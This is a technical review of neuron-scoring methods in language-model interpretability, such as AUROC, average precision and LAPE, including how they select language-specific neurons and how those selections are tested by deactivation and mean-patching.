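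AUROC and the mean difference compare activations on tokens with the concept to activations on tokens without it, so the number of each doesn't matter. Overlap and average precision are closer to what a reader would find among the tokens that activate the neuron, where originally three of four had the concept but now only three of thirteen do.

The lower average precision doesn't mean the neuron has become less informative. An uninformative neuron would score about 0.40 on the original tokens and about 0.06 on the new ones, so the example neuron went from roughly twice the chance level to six times it. Average precisions for concepts of different frequency are therefore not directly comparable.

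AUROC has a more serious problem with rare concepts. Suppose 100 tokens in a corpus of 100,000 name a country. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on exactly those tokens and 0 elsewhere, all four of its scores are 1. A second neuron has an activation of 1 on those tokens and on 100 unrelated ones. Half of its activity is unrelated to countries, and its overlap and average precision are both 0.50. However, its AUROC is 0.9995 and its mean difference is 0.999, because the 100 unrelated tokens are only about 0.1% of the 99,900 that don't name a country. Real neurons have noisy activations, so such small differences between them would be easy to miss.

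Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this weakness. They took neurons in vision and language models with their best-matching concepts, deleted half of each concept's labels at random, and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable score should fall, because the remaining labels cover only part of what activates the neuron. IoU fell for 94% of neurons and average precision for 99%, but the mean difference fell for only 60% and AUROC for 53%. Both of the latter failed the test, and the study attributes most such failures to rare concepts. (It calls these versions of AUROC and average precision "inverse", because it treats predicting the neuron from the concept as the standard direction.)

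In the reverse test, the researchers added one false label for every true one. All four scores usually fell, although average precision just missed the pass mark in a simulation with ideal neurons.

In another comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose concepts were already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every neuron-concept pair with each measure and tested how well it ranked the correct pairs above the rest. IoU achieved 0.81, AUROC 0.76, the mean difference 0.70 and average precision 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Average precision may have done poorly because the test pooled concepts with different chance levels, which matters less when ranking neurons for a single concept.

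The best score in this comparison, at 0.88, was the ordinary correlation between activations and labels. It is closely related to the mean difference:

$$\text{correlation} = \text{mean difference} \times \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is the share of tokens with the concept and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the neuron's activations. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the effect of scale, and the square root is small for rare concepts. In the example, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.29 when the other tokens become ten times as common.

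When a concept is rare, a researcher who reports AUROC or a mean difference should also report how many of the tokens that activate the neuron have the concept. Researchers who build their own dataset choose how often the concept appears in it. Average precision will be higher on a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences than on ordinary text, where most concepts are much less common.

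### Average precision applied to languages

Few languages are rare in these studies, because researchers choose how much text to include in each. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, used 500 texts in each of six languages. To find French neurons, they labelled the 500 French texts as positive and the 2,500 others as negative, then computed every neuron's average precision. The chance level for average precision here is about 0.17.

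They adapted the method of Suau and colleagues by averaging each neuron's activations over a text instead of taking the maximum. A neuron that responds to French could have a high maximum on an English text just because the text quotes a French title. The average is high only if the neuron responds to much of the text or very strongly to part of it, so it is better suited to a property that the whole text shares.

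Kojima and colleagues also kept both ends of the ranking, the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. Neurons with very low average precision also carry information about French. A neuron that carries none, such as one that always outputs zero, would score around 0.17. To score lower, a neuron must rank French texts below the others more often than chance would. If all 500 French texts came last, someone could identify French perfectly by looking for the neuron's lowest values, yet the $i$-th French text would have a precision of only $i/(2500+i)$, and the average would be about 0.09.

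Kojima and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked neurons tend to have negative values on the target language. Their definition of a neuron makes negative values more likely. They counted about 1.36 million neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, nearly four times the number of hidden units in its feed-forward blocks, so most of their neurons are outputs of other components. These outputs can be strongly negative, and a large negative value affects the next computation as much as a large positive one. In a ReLU unit, which has no negative values, a low rank would mean that the neuron is active on other languages and mostly inactive on the target language. Setting both the highest- and lowest-ranked neurons to their usual values in a language generally made a model write in that language more often than setting either group alone.

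The neurons selected for any two languages overlapped by less than 5%. In the smallest version tested of XGLM, a multilingual model, the largest overlap was between French and Chinese, which shared 93 of the 2,000 neurons selected for each. Random selections would share about 18. Part of this separation comes from using average precision as the score. A neuron that is equally active on French and Spanish, and inactive on the other languages, has an average precision of around 0.50 for each, so neurons that respond to only one of them can easily outrank it.

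Fixing the number of neurons is also a choice, and it gives every language 2,000 whether or not the model has that many neurons that distinguish it. German gets as many as French in BLOOM, even though BLOOM's listed training data include no German. Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, rank language neurons by AUROC and keep only the highest-ranked. They chose how many to keep by weighing more output in the target language against worse prediction of ordinary text, and settled on 100 neurons in a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM and 2,000 in each of two other models. Their texts are translations of the same passages, so a neuron cannot score well just because the French texts are about different topics.

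### Do the rankings agree?

It is hard to tell which score finds the right neurons, because for most concepts nobody knows which neurons those are. A common check is to train a classifier on the selected neurons and measure how accurately it predicts the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a weak test. A classifier trained on 100 random neurons from a layer of BERT reached an average accuracy of 92% on parts of speech, compared with 96% for one trained on the top 100 neurons from Probeless.

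Fan and colleagues compared six neuron-ranking methods by how much their selections agreed. Two were IoU and a version of Probeless that keeps the sign of the mean difference. The other four train classifiers. Lasso, Ridge and ElasticNet are linear classifiers that penalise large weights in different ways, and the fourth assumes that activations are normally distributed. For each concept, the researchers took each method's top 10, 30 or 50 of the 768 neurons in a layer. They scored a method by the average overlap between its selection and those of the other methods. A second score, NeuronVote, is the overlap between the method's selection and a consensus of the other methods' rankings, in which higher-ranked neurons get more points.

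| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| ElasticNet | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Bell-curve classifier | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random selection | 0.021 | 0.021 |

These results from Fan and colleagues are for parts of speech in BERT. They call Probeless the most consistent method, and for parts of speech it had the highest NeuronVote in eight of nine combinations of model and layer. They also write in their summary that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but only the closest pairs did. Probeless and ElasticNet shared up to 66%, and ElasticNet and Lasso up to 64%. Probeless and IoU, the two methods that work directly from activation statistics, never shared more than 30%.

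Agreement well above the random level is evidence that the methods are detecting a real pattern in the data, but much weaker evidence that they have found the neurons for the concept. All six methods use the same activations, labels and corpus, so they can make the same mistake. For example, if most proper nouns in the corpus start with a capital letter, all six could agree perfectly on neurons that respond to capital letters.

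The voting methods are not independent either. Three of the six are variants of the same linear classifier, and one of these, ElasticNet, combines the penalties of the other two. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and that a method finding good neurons that the others miss would get a low score, but they consider this unlikely with a diverse set of methods. When they test a new method, MeanSelect, they take its high agreement with the others as a reason for confidence. But MeanSelect is the mean difference divided by the neuron's range, so it agrees with Probeless largely because their formulas are similar.

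The vote and the label-deletion test also favour different scores. The mean difference came first in the vote but failed the deletion test, while IoU passed the test but ranked near the bottom of the vote. These results are compatible because the vote measures agreement between rankings and the test measures sensitivity to wrong labels, but they show that a consensus can favour a score with a known weakness.

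Antverg and Belinkov provide more direct evidence for Probeless. They ranked neurons with Probeless, a linear probe and the bell-curve classifier, then modified the top-ranked neurons in the model. The neurons chosen by Probeless had the largest effect on the model's predictions about the attribute, although Probeless did not excel when they judged the rankings by classification accuracy.

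## Activation probability and entropy: how language-specific neurons are selected

Average precision compares one language with all the others combined, so researchers have to compute it separately for each language. Tang and colleagues' score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), instead reduces a neuron's activity across all the languages to one number. Several later studies use LAPE, some with different thresholds or an extra term.

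### The procedure

LAPE depends on how often a neuron is active but not on how strongly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run text in each language, such as Tang and colleagues' 100 million Wikipedia tokens, through the model and count the tokens on which a neuron's gate activation is above zero. Their share is the neuron's activation probability $p_k$ for language $k$.
2. Drop every neuron whose activation probability doesn't exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.
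3. Divide each remaining neuron's activation probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one: $q_k = p_k / \sum_m p_m$.
4. Compute the entropy of these shares: $\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$.
5. Select the neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all neurons in the model, and assign each one to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the threshold.

The entropy is 0 if all of a neuron's activity is in one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron is equally active in all of them. For seven languages the maximum is 1.95.

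Tang and colleagues describe the threshold as a refinement applied after the 1% cut. However, they end up with about 23,000 neurons, which is 1% of the model's 2.29 million, so the threshold cannot have removed many after the cut. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) state that they apply the threshold first.

### Five neurons and four languages

The activation probabilities below are invented.

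| Neuron | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| E | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |

Dividing neuron A's activation probabilities by their sum, 0.75, gives shares of 0.80 for French and 0.067 for each of the other three languages. The French share contributes −0.80 × ln 0.80 = 0.18 to the entropy, and each of the other three also contributes 0.18, for a total of 0.72.

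Neuron B is also active twelve times as often on French as on each other language, and it has the same entropy as neuron A because the scaling preserves only these ratios. But B is active on only about one French token in 83. Entropy can't separate the two neurons, so LAPE needs the activity threshold, which A passes and B fails because it is so rarely active. B's preference for French needn't be a sampling accident. In 100 million tokens per language, B would be active on 1.2 million French tokens and 100,000 tokens in each other language.

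Neuron C is active on 90% of French tokens and 60% of tokens in the other languages. This difference of 0.30 barely lowers its entropy, which is close to the maximum of 1.39, so LAPE would rank C among the least language-specific neurons. But in a passage of 100 tokens, C would be active on about 90 if the passage were French and about 60 if it were not, and that difference is often enough to tell French passages from others.

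D has a lower entropy than A, although D is equally active on two languages and A is much more active on one than on the others. A's small amount of activity on those other languages raises its LAPE score. The procedure would select both neurons and assign D to French and Spanish. Neuron E also identifies French, by being inactive on it, but its entropy is high because its activity is spread over the other three languages. Kojima and colleagues would keep a neuron like E, because it would be at the bottom of their average-precision ranking for French.

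### What the activity threshold removes

A threshold of 0.515 is high, since an average neuron's gate activation is positive on about a quarter of tokens. Suppose a neuron is active only on the French word "les", which makes up 2% of French tokens. Its entropy would be zero, the lowest possible, but the threshold would exclude it. The neurons that LAPE selects are active on more than half of the tokens in at least one language, so they usually respond to many different words.

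In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied LAPE without thresholds to study how pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing some of its weights, affects language-specific neurons. They computed LAPE over seven languages for the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, sorted the neurons by LAPE and divided them into groups of 2%. The group with the lowest LAPE also had the lowest activation probabilities. Without a threshold, the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE would therefore consist largely of neurons like B.

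The threshold may discard neurons that are rarely active but have a large effect when they are, because LAPE does not measure the size of activations. Kurz and colleagues found that neurons with low LAPE tend to have large outputs despite their low activation probabilities.

### How many neurons each language gets

The table gives each language's share of the training data and the number of neurons that Tang and colleagues assigned to it in the largest LLaMA-2 and in a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, which was trained on a more even mix of languages. The BLOOM neuron counts are sums over its layers.

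| Language | LLaMA-2 training data | LLaMA-2 70B neurons | BLOOM training data | BLOOM 7B neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 836 | 33.68% | 445 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 18.13% | 653 |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 14.46% | 680 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 12.16% | 918 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.04% | 551 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 1.39% | 2,823 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 0.00% | not tested |

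The counts in the LLaMA-2 column add up to about 34,500, an average of 1.5 languages for each of the 23,000 selected neurons, so many "language-specific" neurons belong to more than one language. Chinese and Japanese share about 25% of their neurons, which Tang and colleagues think is likely due to the languages' shared characters. They observe that neurons in larger models tend to be specific to a single language.

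English has far fewer language-specific neurons than any other language in LLaMA-2. Tang and colleagues speculate that the model needs fewer neurons to support English because it is the dominant language. BLOOM partly fits this conjecture, since English is less dominant there and its neuron count is much closer to those of most other languages.

Training data does not explain the rest of the table, though. In LLaMA-2, Indonesian had about a fifth as much data as French but has slightly more neurons. In BLOOM, Vietnamese had twice as much data as Indonesian but has only a fifth as many neurons.

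Tang and colleagues also looked for a dominant language in the models' vectors for whole texts. They shifted the vectors of every language so that their average matched that of a target language, and then measured how similar the translations of a text were. In LLaMA-2, similarity was clearly highest with English as the target. In BLOOM, several targets gave high similarity, including English and Chinese. This supports the idea that LLaMA-2 arranges other languages around English, but it does not show that the model uses fewer neurons for English.

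### Where in the model they are

In the largest LLaMA-2, which has 80 layers, the selected neurons are mostly in the early and late layers. The second layer accounts for about 20% of the assignments to languages, and the last four layers for another 19%. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 selected neurons each.

To explain this pattern, Tang and colleagues compared the vectors of translated texts layer by layer. The similarity between languages rises quickly in the first layers, peaks and then declines, roughly the reverse of the neuron counts. They suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation, that the late layers convert that representation back into the words of a particular language, and that both conversions require language-specific neurons. The two curves are consistent with this account but are only indirect evidence for it.

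BLOOM doesn't show the same pattern. It has no selected neurons in its first four layers, and the first 20 of its 30 layers account for only 74 of about 6,070 assignments. The last five layers account for 89%. If early layers generally need language-specific neurons to reach a shared representation, BLOOM's early layers should have some too. They may have neurons that prefer one language but are not active enough to pass the threshold.

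Newer models look more like BLOOM, with language-specific neurons concentrated in later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two Aya Expanse models, using 500 megabytes of web and Wikipedia text in each of 21 languages. In Llama 3.1, most of the neurons were in layers 17 to 28, peaking in layers 27 and 28, and few were before layer 16. The other models had a similar distribution. Gurgurov and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings for models including BLOOM, but BLOOM's layer counts already show the same late concentration.

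They also found large overlaps between related languages. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, or 77% of the Dutch neurons and 59% of the Afrikaans ones. Tibetan has 1,492 neurons, more than twice as many as Chinese (681), but shares few of them with languages written in the Latin script.

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex writing systems require more specialised neurons. The entropy formula may also affect how many neurons each language gets. Their set includes six closely related Germanic languages, not counting English. A neuron that is equally active on all six and inactive on the rest has an entropy of ln 6 = 1.79, but one that is active only on Tibetan has an entropy of 0. A language with no close relatives in the set therefore tends to get more neurons, even if the model treats all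 languages the same way.

### Rival scores

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three other ways of selecting 1% of a model, and with random selection:

- **Activation probability alone** selects a neuron for a language if it is active on more than 95% of that language's tokens. This involves no comparison between languages. A neuron active on 96% of tokens in every language would count as specific to all of them, and neuron A, at 60%, would not count as French.
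- **Activation value entropy** replaces each activation probability with the neuron's mean activation in that language, then scales the means and computes the entropy as before. Strong activations then carry more weight, as they do in a difference of means. Means can also be negative in a model with a smooth activation function, and a negative share has no logarithm, so this score needs an additional rule for such cases.
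- **Parameter variation** selects individual weights instead of neurons. Tang and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on 52,000 instructions in each language and looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the others.

They tested each method by setting the neurons it selected to zero in the smallest LLaMA-2 and measuring how much worse the model predicted text in each language. Zeroing the neurons LAPE selected for a language mainly affected that language. The entropy of mean values came closest to this result, but zeroing one language's neurons sometimes affected another language, as when Indonesian neurons affected Spanish. The other methods showed no clear pattern by language.

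Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, proposed a score that does not depend on which other languages are in the set. The score is the share of a language's tokens on which the neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile, such as the 90th, of the overall activation distribution. Their formula, taken literally, uses the percentile of the neuron's own activations in that language, so with the 90th percentile every neuron would score about 10% and the score could not rank them. They chose a percentile instead of a threshold of zero partly because negative activations can also carry information.

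The drawback of leaving the other languages out of the score is that a neuron with strong activations in every language can rank highly for all of them. Mondal and colleagues selected neurons with both methods in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo and found that the two selections were largely disjoint. Two studies of "language-specific neurons" in the same model can therefore be about almost entirely different neurons.

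### Adding a reward for activity

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, argue that dividing neurons into language-specific and general ones leaves out those that several languages share. They changed the score to

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathrm{LAPE} - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

and again select the lowest 1%. The second term favours neurons that are very active in at least one language, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. With $\lambda = 1$, neuron A scores 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, neuron B 0.71 and neuron C 1.37 − 0.90 = 0.47. A neuron that is rarely active no longer ties with one that is active on most French tokens.

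If the weight $\lambda$ were above about 2.2, neuron C would rank ahead of neuron A because C's high activation probability in French would outweigh its lack of specificity. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ automatically to try to exclude neurons that are active in all languages.

They then count the languages in which each selected neuron's activation probability exceeds the 95th percentile. A neuron that exceeds it in one language is language-specific, and a neuron that exceeds it in several but not all is "language-related". Neurons with high activation probabilities in all the languages are general. This definition of "specific" is stricter than that of Tang and colleagues, who would call neuron D specific to both French and Spanish.

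Zhang and colleagues mostly used a Mistral-based model trained for mathematics and recorded its neurons' activity on answers to maths problems in ten languages. Language-specific and language-related neurons were common in the first layers, almost absent in the middle and common again near the end, as in LLaMA-2. In the last layer, however, general neurons were the most common. They speculate that this is related to the vocabulary all languages share.

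When the selection was repeated on a second set of maths problems, about 81% of the language-specific neurons and 92% of the language-related neurons were the same. This shows some stability, but both datasets contain the same kind of text.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the counts changed under a training method that brings a model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones. After training with Chinese and German, those two languages had on average 37 fewer language-specific neurons and 232 more language-related ones. The languages left out of this training changed almost as much, with 36 fewer language-specific neurons and 205 more language-related ones. They suggest that the newly shared neurons help explain why the model's accuracy also improved in most of those languages.

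English again had low counts, with 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons, against averages of 613 and 2,006 for the other languages. Zhang and colleagues explain this differently from Tang and colleagues. They think the model has many neurons for English but also uses them for nearly every other language, so the method classifies them as general. Neuron C would illustrate this if its first column were English instead of French. The low count alone doesn't show whether the model has few English neurons or shares most of them with other languages.

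### The effect of the thresholds

The procedure requires choosing an activity threshold and a percentage of neurons to keep. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls LAPE "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds" and applies it to English and 11 programming languages, including Python, Java, C# and Rust, in CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

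The 95th percentile corresponded to an activation probability of 0.531 in CodeLlama and 0.554 in Llama 3.1, so the same rule sets a different threshold in each model. A threshold can also separate nearly equal values. Suppose a neuron has activation probabilities of 0.60 on French, 0.50 on Spanish and 0.02 on both German and Chinese. It is assigned only to French if the threshold is 0.515, but to both French and Spanish if the threshold is 0.49.

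The percentage sets how many neurons count as language-specific. Gurgurov and colleagues tried values from 1% to 5%, and Tang and colleagues went up to 10% in one experiment. A percentage always selects some neurons, but the number can differ between languages, which makes it hard to compare the effects of deactivating each language's neurons. Kargaran and colleagues therefore selected the same number for every language, about 400 under the default settings.

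This makes the comparison fairer, but some languages may not have that many neurons of their own, as may also be the case with Kojima and colleagues' fixed 2,000. In Llama 3.1, deactivating the neurons selected for C# or Java affected other programming languages nearly as much as the intended one. C# and Java are also the languages whose code the model represents most similarly to equivalent code in other languages. In CodeLlama, only English showed a clear separation. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because its later training focused on code.

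The layer pattern also depended on whether neurons shared between languages were included. With 1,400 neurons selected per language, most were in layers 0 to 4 of both models, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. The neurons selected for only one programming language were mostly in the last three layers.

### The languages in the comparison

LAPE is relative to a set of languages. Tang and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that with only one language there is no basis for calling a neuron specific to it. Adding a language to the set can also change the result, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a neuron's activation probabilities are 0.60 on French, 0.55 on Spanish and 0.05 on both German and Chinese. If the set contains only French, German and Chinese, its LAPE is 0.51, and it looks like a French neuron. If the set also includes Spanish, its LAPE rises to 0.97.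 The maximum possible LAPE rises only from 1.10 to 1.39, so the neuron goes from 46% of the maximum to 70%.

The maximum LAPE value depends on the number of languages, so values from studies that use different numbers are not directly comparable. An entropy of 1.5 is 77% of the maximum for seven languages and 49% for 21. Comparing ranks removes the difference in scale, but the ranks still depend on which languages each study includes.

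Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of languages might matter. With 21 natural languages, Gurgurov and colleagues found few selected neurons in the early layers. With programming languages and English, Kargaran and colleagues found most of them in the first five layers. The studies also used different corpora and different ways of choosing the number of neurons, so the set of languages may not explain the whole difference. But which layers contain the selected neurons clearly depends on more than the model itself.

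English changes even more depending on which languages it is compared with. LAPE assigns it few neurons when the others are natural languages. When the others were programming languages, Kargaran and colleagues could select English neurons in both models whose deactivation harmed English but had little effect on code. Some of these neurons may respond to ordinary prose in any language, so they would count as English neurons in a comparison with Python and Java but as general ones in a comparison with French and Chinese.

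## Comparing whole activation distributions between languages

LAPE records only whether a neuron's gate activation is above zero. Suppose a neuron's gate activation is around 3 on French tokens and around 1 on all others. It is positive on nearly every token, so its entropy is close to the maximum, although anyone who saw the values could tell which tokens were French. A second neuron might have values around −0.25 on French and −0.05 elsewhere. Its activation probability is zero in every language, so it fails the activity threshold. (With Swish, gate activations never fall below about −0.28, so differences among negative values are always small.)

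Entropy also doesn't depend on which languages a neuron is active on. A neuron that is active only on French and Spanish, and equally on both, has the same LAPE as one that is active only on French and Chinese, and equally on both.

### Partial remedies

Mondal and colleagues' percentile score replaces the cut-off of zero with a high percentile, such as the 90th. That percentile has to come from a wider pool than the neuron's own activations in one language. If the pool were the activations of all the neurons in the model, a neuron would score highly when its activations were often among the model's largest. If the pool were the neuron's own activations across seven equally represented languages, a neuron whose top tenth of activations was entirely French would score 0.70 for French and 0 for the other languages. With a cut-off of 2, either version would separate activations of 3 from activations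 of 1 but treat 1 and −0.2 alike.

*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) counts a neuron as active when its absolute value exceeds a threshold. It compares the neurons active on the last token of the same question in several languages. The score is the number of neurons active in all the languages, multiplied by the number of languages and divided by the sum of the active-neuron counts for each language. If 100 neurons are active in French and 120 in Spanish, and 66 are active in both, the score is 2 × 66/220 = 0.60. Because the absolute value ignores sign, a neuron at +2 in one language and −2 in the other would count as shared.

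To measure how languages are related, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) selects the most frequently active neurons for each language, then compares the activation frequencies of those that two languages share. But some neurons are frequently active in every language, and these reveal little about any particular pair. The paper describes LAPE as less effective for this purpose, though researchers can also compare the neurons LAPE selects for each language, as Gurgurov and colleagues did for Swedish and Danish.

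### From distributions to clusters

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* addresses all these losses by comparing a neuron's full range of gate activations between every pair of languages. The researchers ran 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language through the model and made a histogram of each neuron's activations in each language. They then computed the overlap coefficient, which is the area that two distributions share:

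$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of the activation value $v$ in language $k$. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that have no values in common. With histograms, it is enough to take the smaller of the two shares in each bin and add them up. The study used 400 bins, but four are enough for an invented example:

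| | Below 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The activation probability is 0.90 in all three languages, so LAPE is at its maximum. For French and Chinese, the smaller shares are 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to 0.30. The full matrix is:

| | French | Spanish | Chinese |
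|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Spanish | 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 |

The method next splits the languages into two clusters, choosing the split that minimizes the highest overlap between a language in one cluster and a language in the other. Separating French or Spanish from the other two leaves a highest overlap of 0.90. Separating Chinese leaves 0.35, so this is the best split. The method selects the neuron if this value is at or below a threshold, which the researchers set at a low percentile of the overlaps in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the threshold was 0.40, and 3,626 of 458,752 neurons passed.

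If a token is equally likely to be in either of two languages whose activation distributions have overlap $S$, the best possible guess of its language from the neuron's activation is right with probability $1 - S/2$. The threshold of 0.40 therefore corresponds to 80% accuracy from one neuron and one token. Neuron C from the previous section, active on 90% of French tokens and 60% of others, would have an overlap of 0.70 if its distributions differed only in how often it was active, so it would not pass.

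The smaller cluster becomes the neuron's language set. A neuron with one language in its set is a single-language neuron, and one with two or three is a multi-language neuron. The neuron in the example is a Chinese neuron. Neuron E, inactive on French and active on 60% of tokens in each other language, would barely pass and count as French, because the rule selects the language that differs, not the most active one. Which cluster is smaller also depends on the languages compared. The study used the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues and lists this small number as a limitation.

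Most details of the procedure matter little. Using 50 bins instead of 400 left the selection almost unchanged, and only 50 of the selected neurons had a clearly separate third group of languages. Other measures of the difference between two distributions selected nearly the same neurons, as long as they did not depend on the scale of the activations. Two measures that did depend on scale tended to select neurons with widely varying activations, and patching those neurons had effects less specific to the target language. The difference of means has a similar weakness.

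### Testing the selected neurons

The researchers tested the selection with mean-patching. On text from each language, they replaced the activations of that language's neurons with their averages over the other languages and measured how much the negative log-likelihood rose. In Llama 3.1 8B, they compared 2,972 single-language neurons with 4,587 neurons selected by LAPE. On Wikipedia text, the harm per neuron to the target language was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE and 3.1 times as large as with Zhang and colleagues' score.

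Averages per neuron favour smaller selections, because a larger one usually includes weaker neurons. The study therefore also selected equal numbers of neurons with each method and divided the average harm in the target languages by the average harm in the others. This ratio was 4 to 8 times LAPE's in Llama 3.1 and 18 to 32 times LAPE's in SmolLM3 3B. Compared with the ratio for Zhang and colleagues' score, it was only 1.1 to 1.9 times as high in Llama 3.1 and 2.6 to 3.5 times as high in SmolLM3.

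LAPE and the new method have only 989 neurons in common in Llama 3.1. Patching the 1,983 neurons that only the new method selected raised the negative log-likelihood in the target language by 0.30 on average. Patching the 3,598 that only LAPE selected raised it by 0.10.

The result depends heavily on the intervention, though. Averaging the study's Wikipedia figures over the seven target languages gives:

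| Model | LAPE, deactivation | Single-language neurons, deactivation | LAPE, mean-patching | Single-language neurons, mean-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.85 |

A rise of 1.20 means that perplexity more than triples. Deactivating either selection does about equal harm in every model, although the new selection has fewer neurons. Only mean-patching produces a large gap between the two, though not in Qwen3. The gap is larger still in Aya-23 8B, a model trained specifically for many languages, at 1.57 against 0.28.

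Mean-patching could favour the new method simply because the method selects neurons whose values differ greatly between languages, so replacing a value with the average from other languages moves it a long way. To check this, the researchers took random neurons from the same layers and moved each by the same number of standard deviations as its counterpart. The negative log-likelihood rose by only 0.013, compared with 1.20 for the selected neurons, and it rose by the same amount in the target language as in the others. This rules out the possibility that moving any neuron by that many standard deviations would do the same damage. However, the control doesn't match the absolute size of the shifts, because a neuron whose activations vary more moves further for the same number of standard deviations.

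### English and negative activations

The effects of deactivating and mean-patching neurons differ most for English. In Llama 3.1, LAPE assigns 61 neurons to English, and neither deactivating nor patching them has much effect. The new method assigns 188 neurons to English. Deactivating these raises the negative log-likelihood on English by 0.011, while mean-patching them raises it by 1.47.

About 70% of the 188 neurons have a negative average activation on English text. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* treats this as evidence that negative values carry information about language. But the average across all 188 is +0.05 on English and +0.69 on other languages, so as a group they resemble neuron E, nearly inactive on English and active elsewhere. Deactivating them changes little because their values are already close to zero. Mean-patching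 instead sets them on English text to the values they normally have on other languages. The resulting damage shows that the model predicts English badly when these neurons are active, not that processing English depends on their activity.

This pattern is largely confined to English. In the three models, between 63% and 72% of English single-language neurons have a negative average on English, while no other language has more than 9%. This difference suggests another explanation for the low English counts under LAPE. A model trained mostly on English may treat it as the default and use neurons to mark non-English text. LAPE would miss such neurons, as it misses neuron E.

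A generation experiment in Llama 3.1 supports this. To switch the output from one language to another, the researchers set the source language's neurons to their average in other languages and the target language's neurons to their average in the target language. They then checked the output with an automatic language identifier. When the source was English, they compared different sets of English neurons:

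| English neurons patched | Share of output in the target language |
|---|---|
| 61 selected by LAPE | 0.01 |
| 68 with a positive average on English | 0.15 |
| 68 with a negative average on English | 0.76 |

These sets each contain 68 neurons, so their size can't explain the difference. Switching into English worked almost every time with LAPE's neurons and with the positive ones (0.97 and 0.96), but this is an easier test because the models often default to English anyway. The study concludes that the negative neurons form a "functionally distinct circuit" for leaving English. The experiment shows that raising these neurons' activations helps the model leave English, but calling them a circuit would also require tracing the connections between them, which the experiment doesn't do.

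### Chinese and Japanese

Chinese is the exception among the single-language results. Llama 3.1 has only 27 neurons that separate Chinese from all six other languages, and patching them had almost no effect. Another 376 neurons are specific to a set of languages that includes Chinese, and for 232 of these the set is Chinese and Japanese. Patching those 232 raised the negative log-likelihood by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Counting only the neurons specific to Chinese alone would therefore miss most of the neurons that distinguish it.

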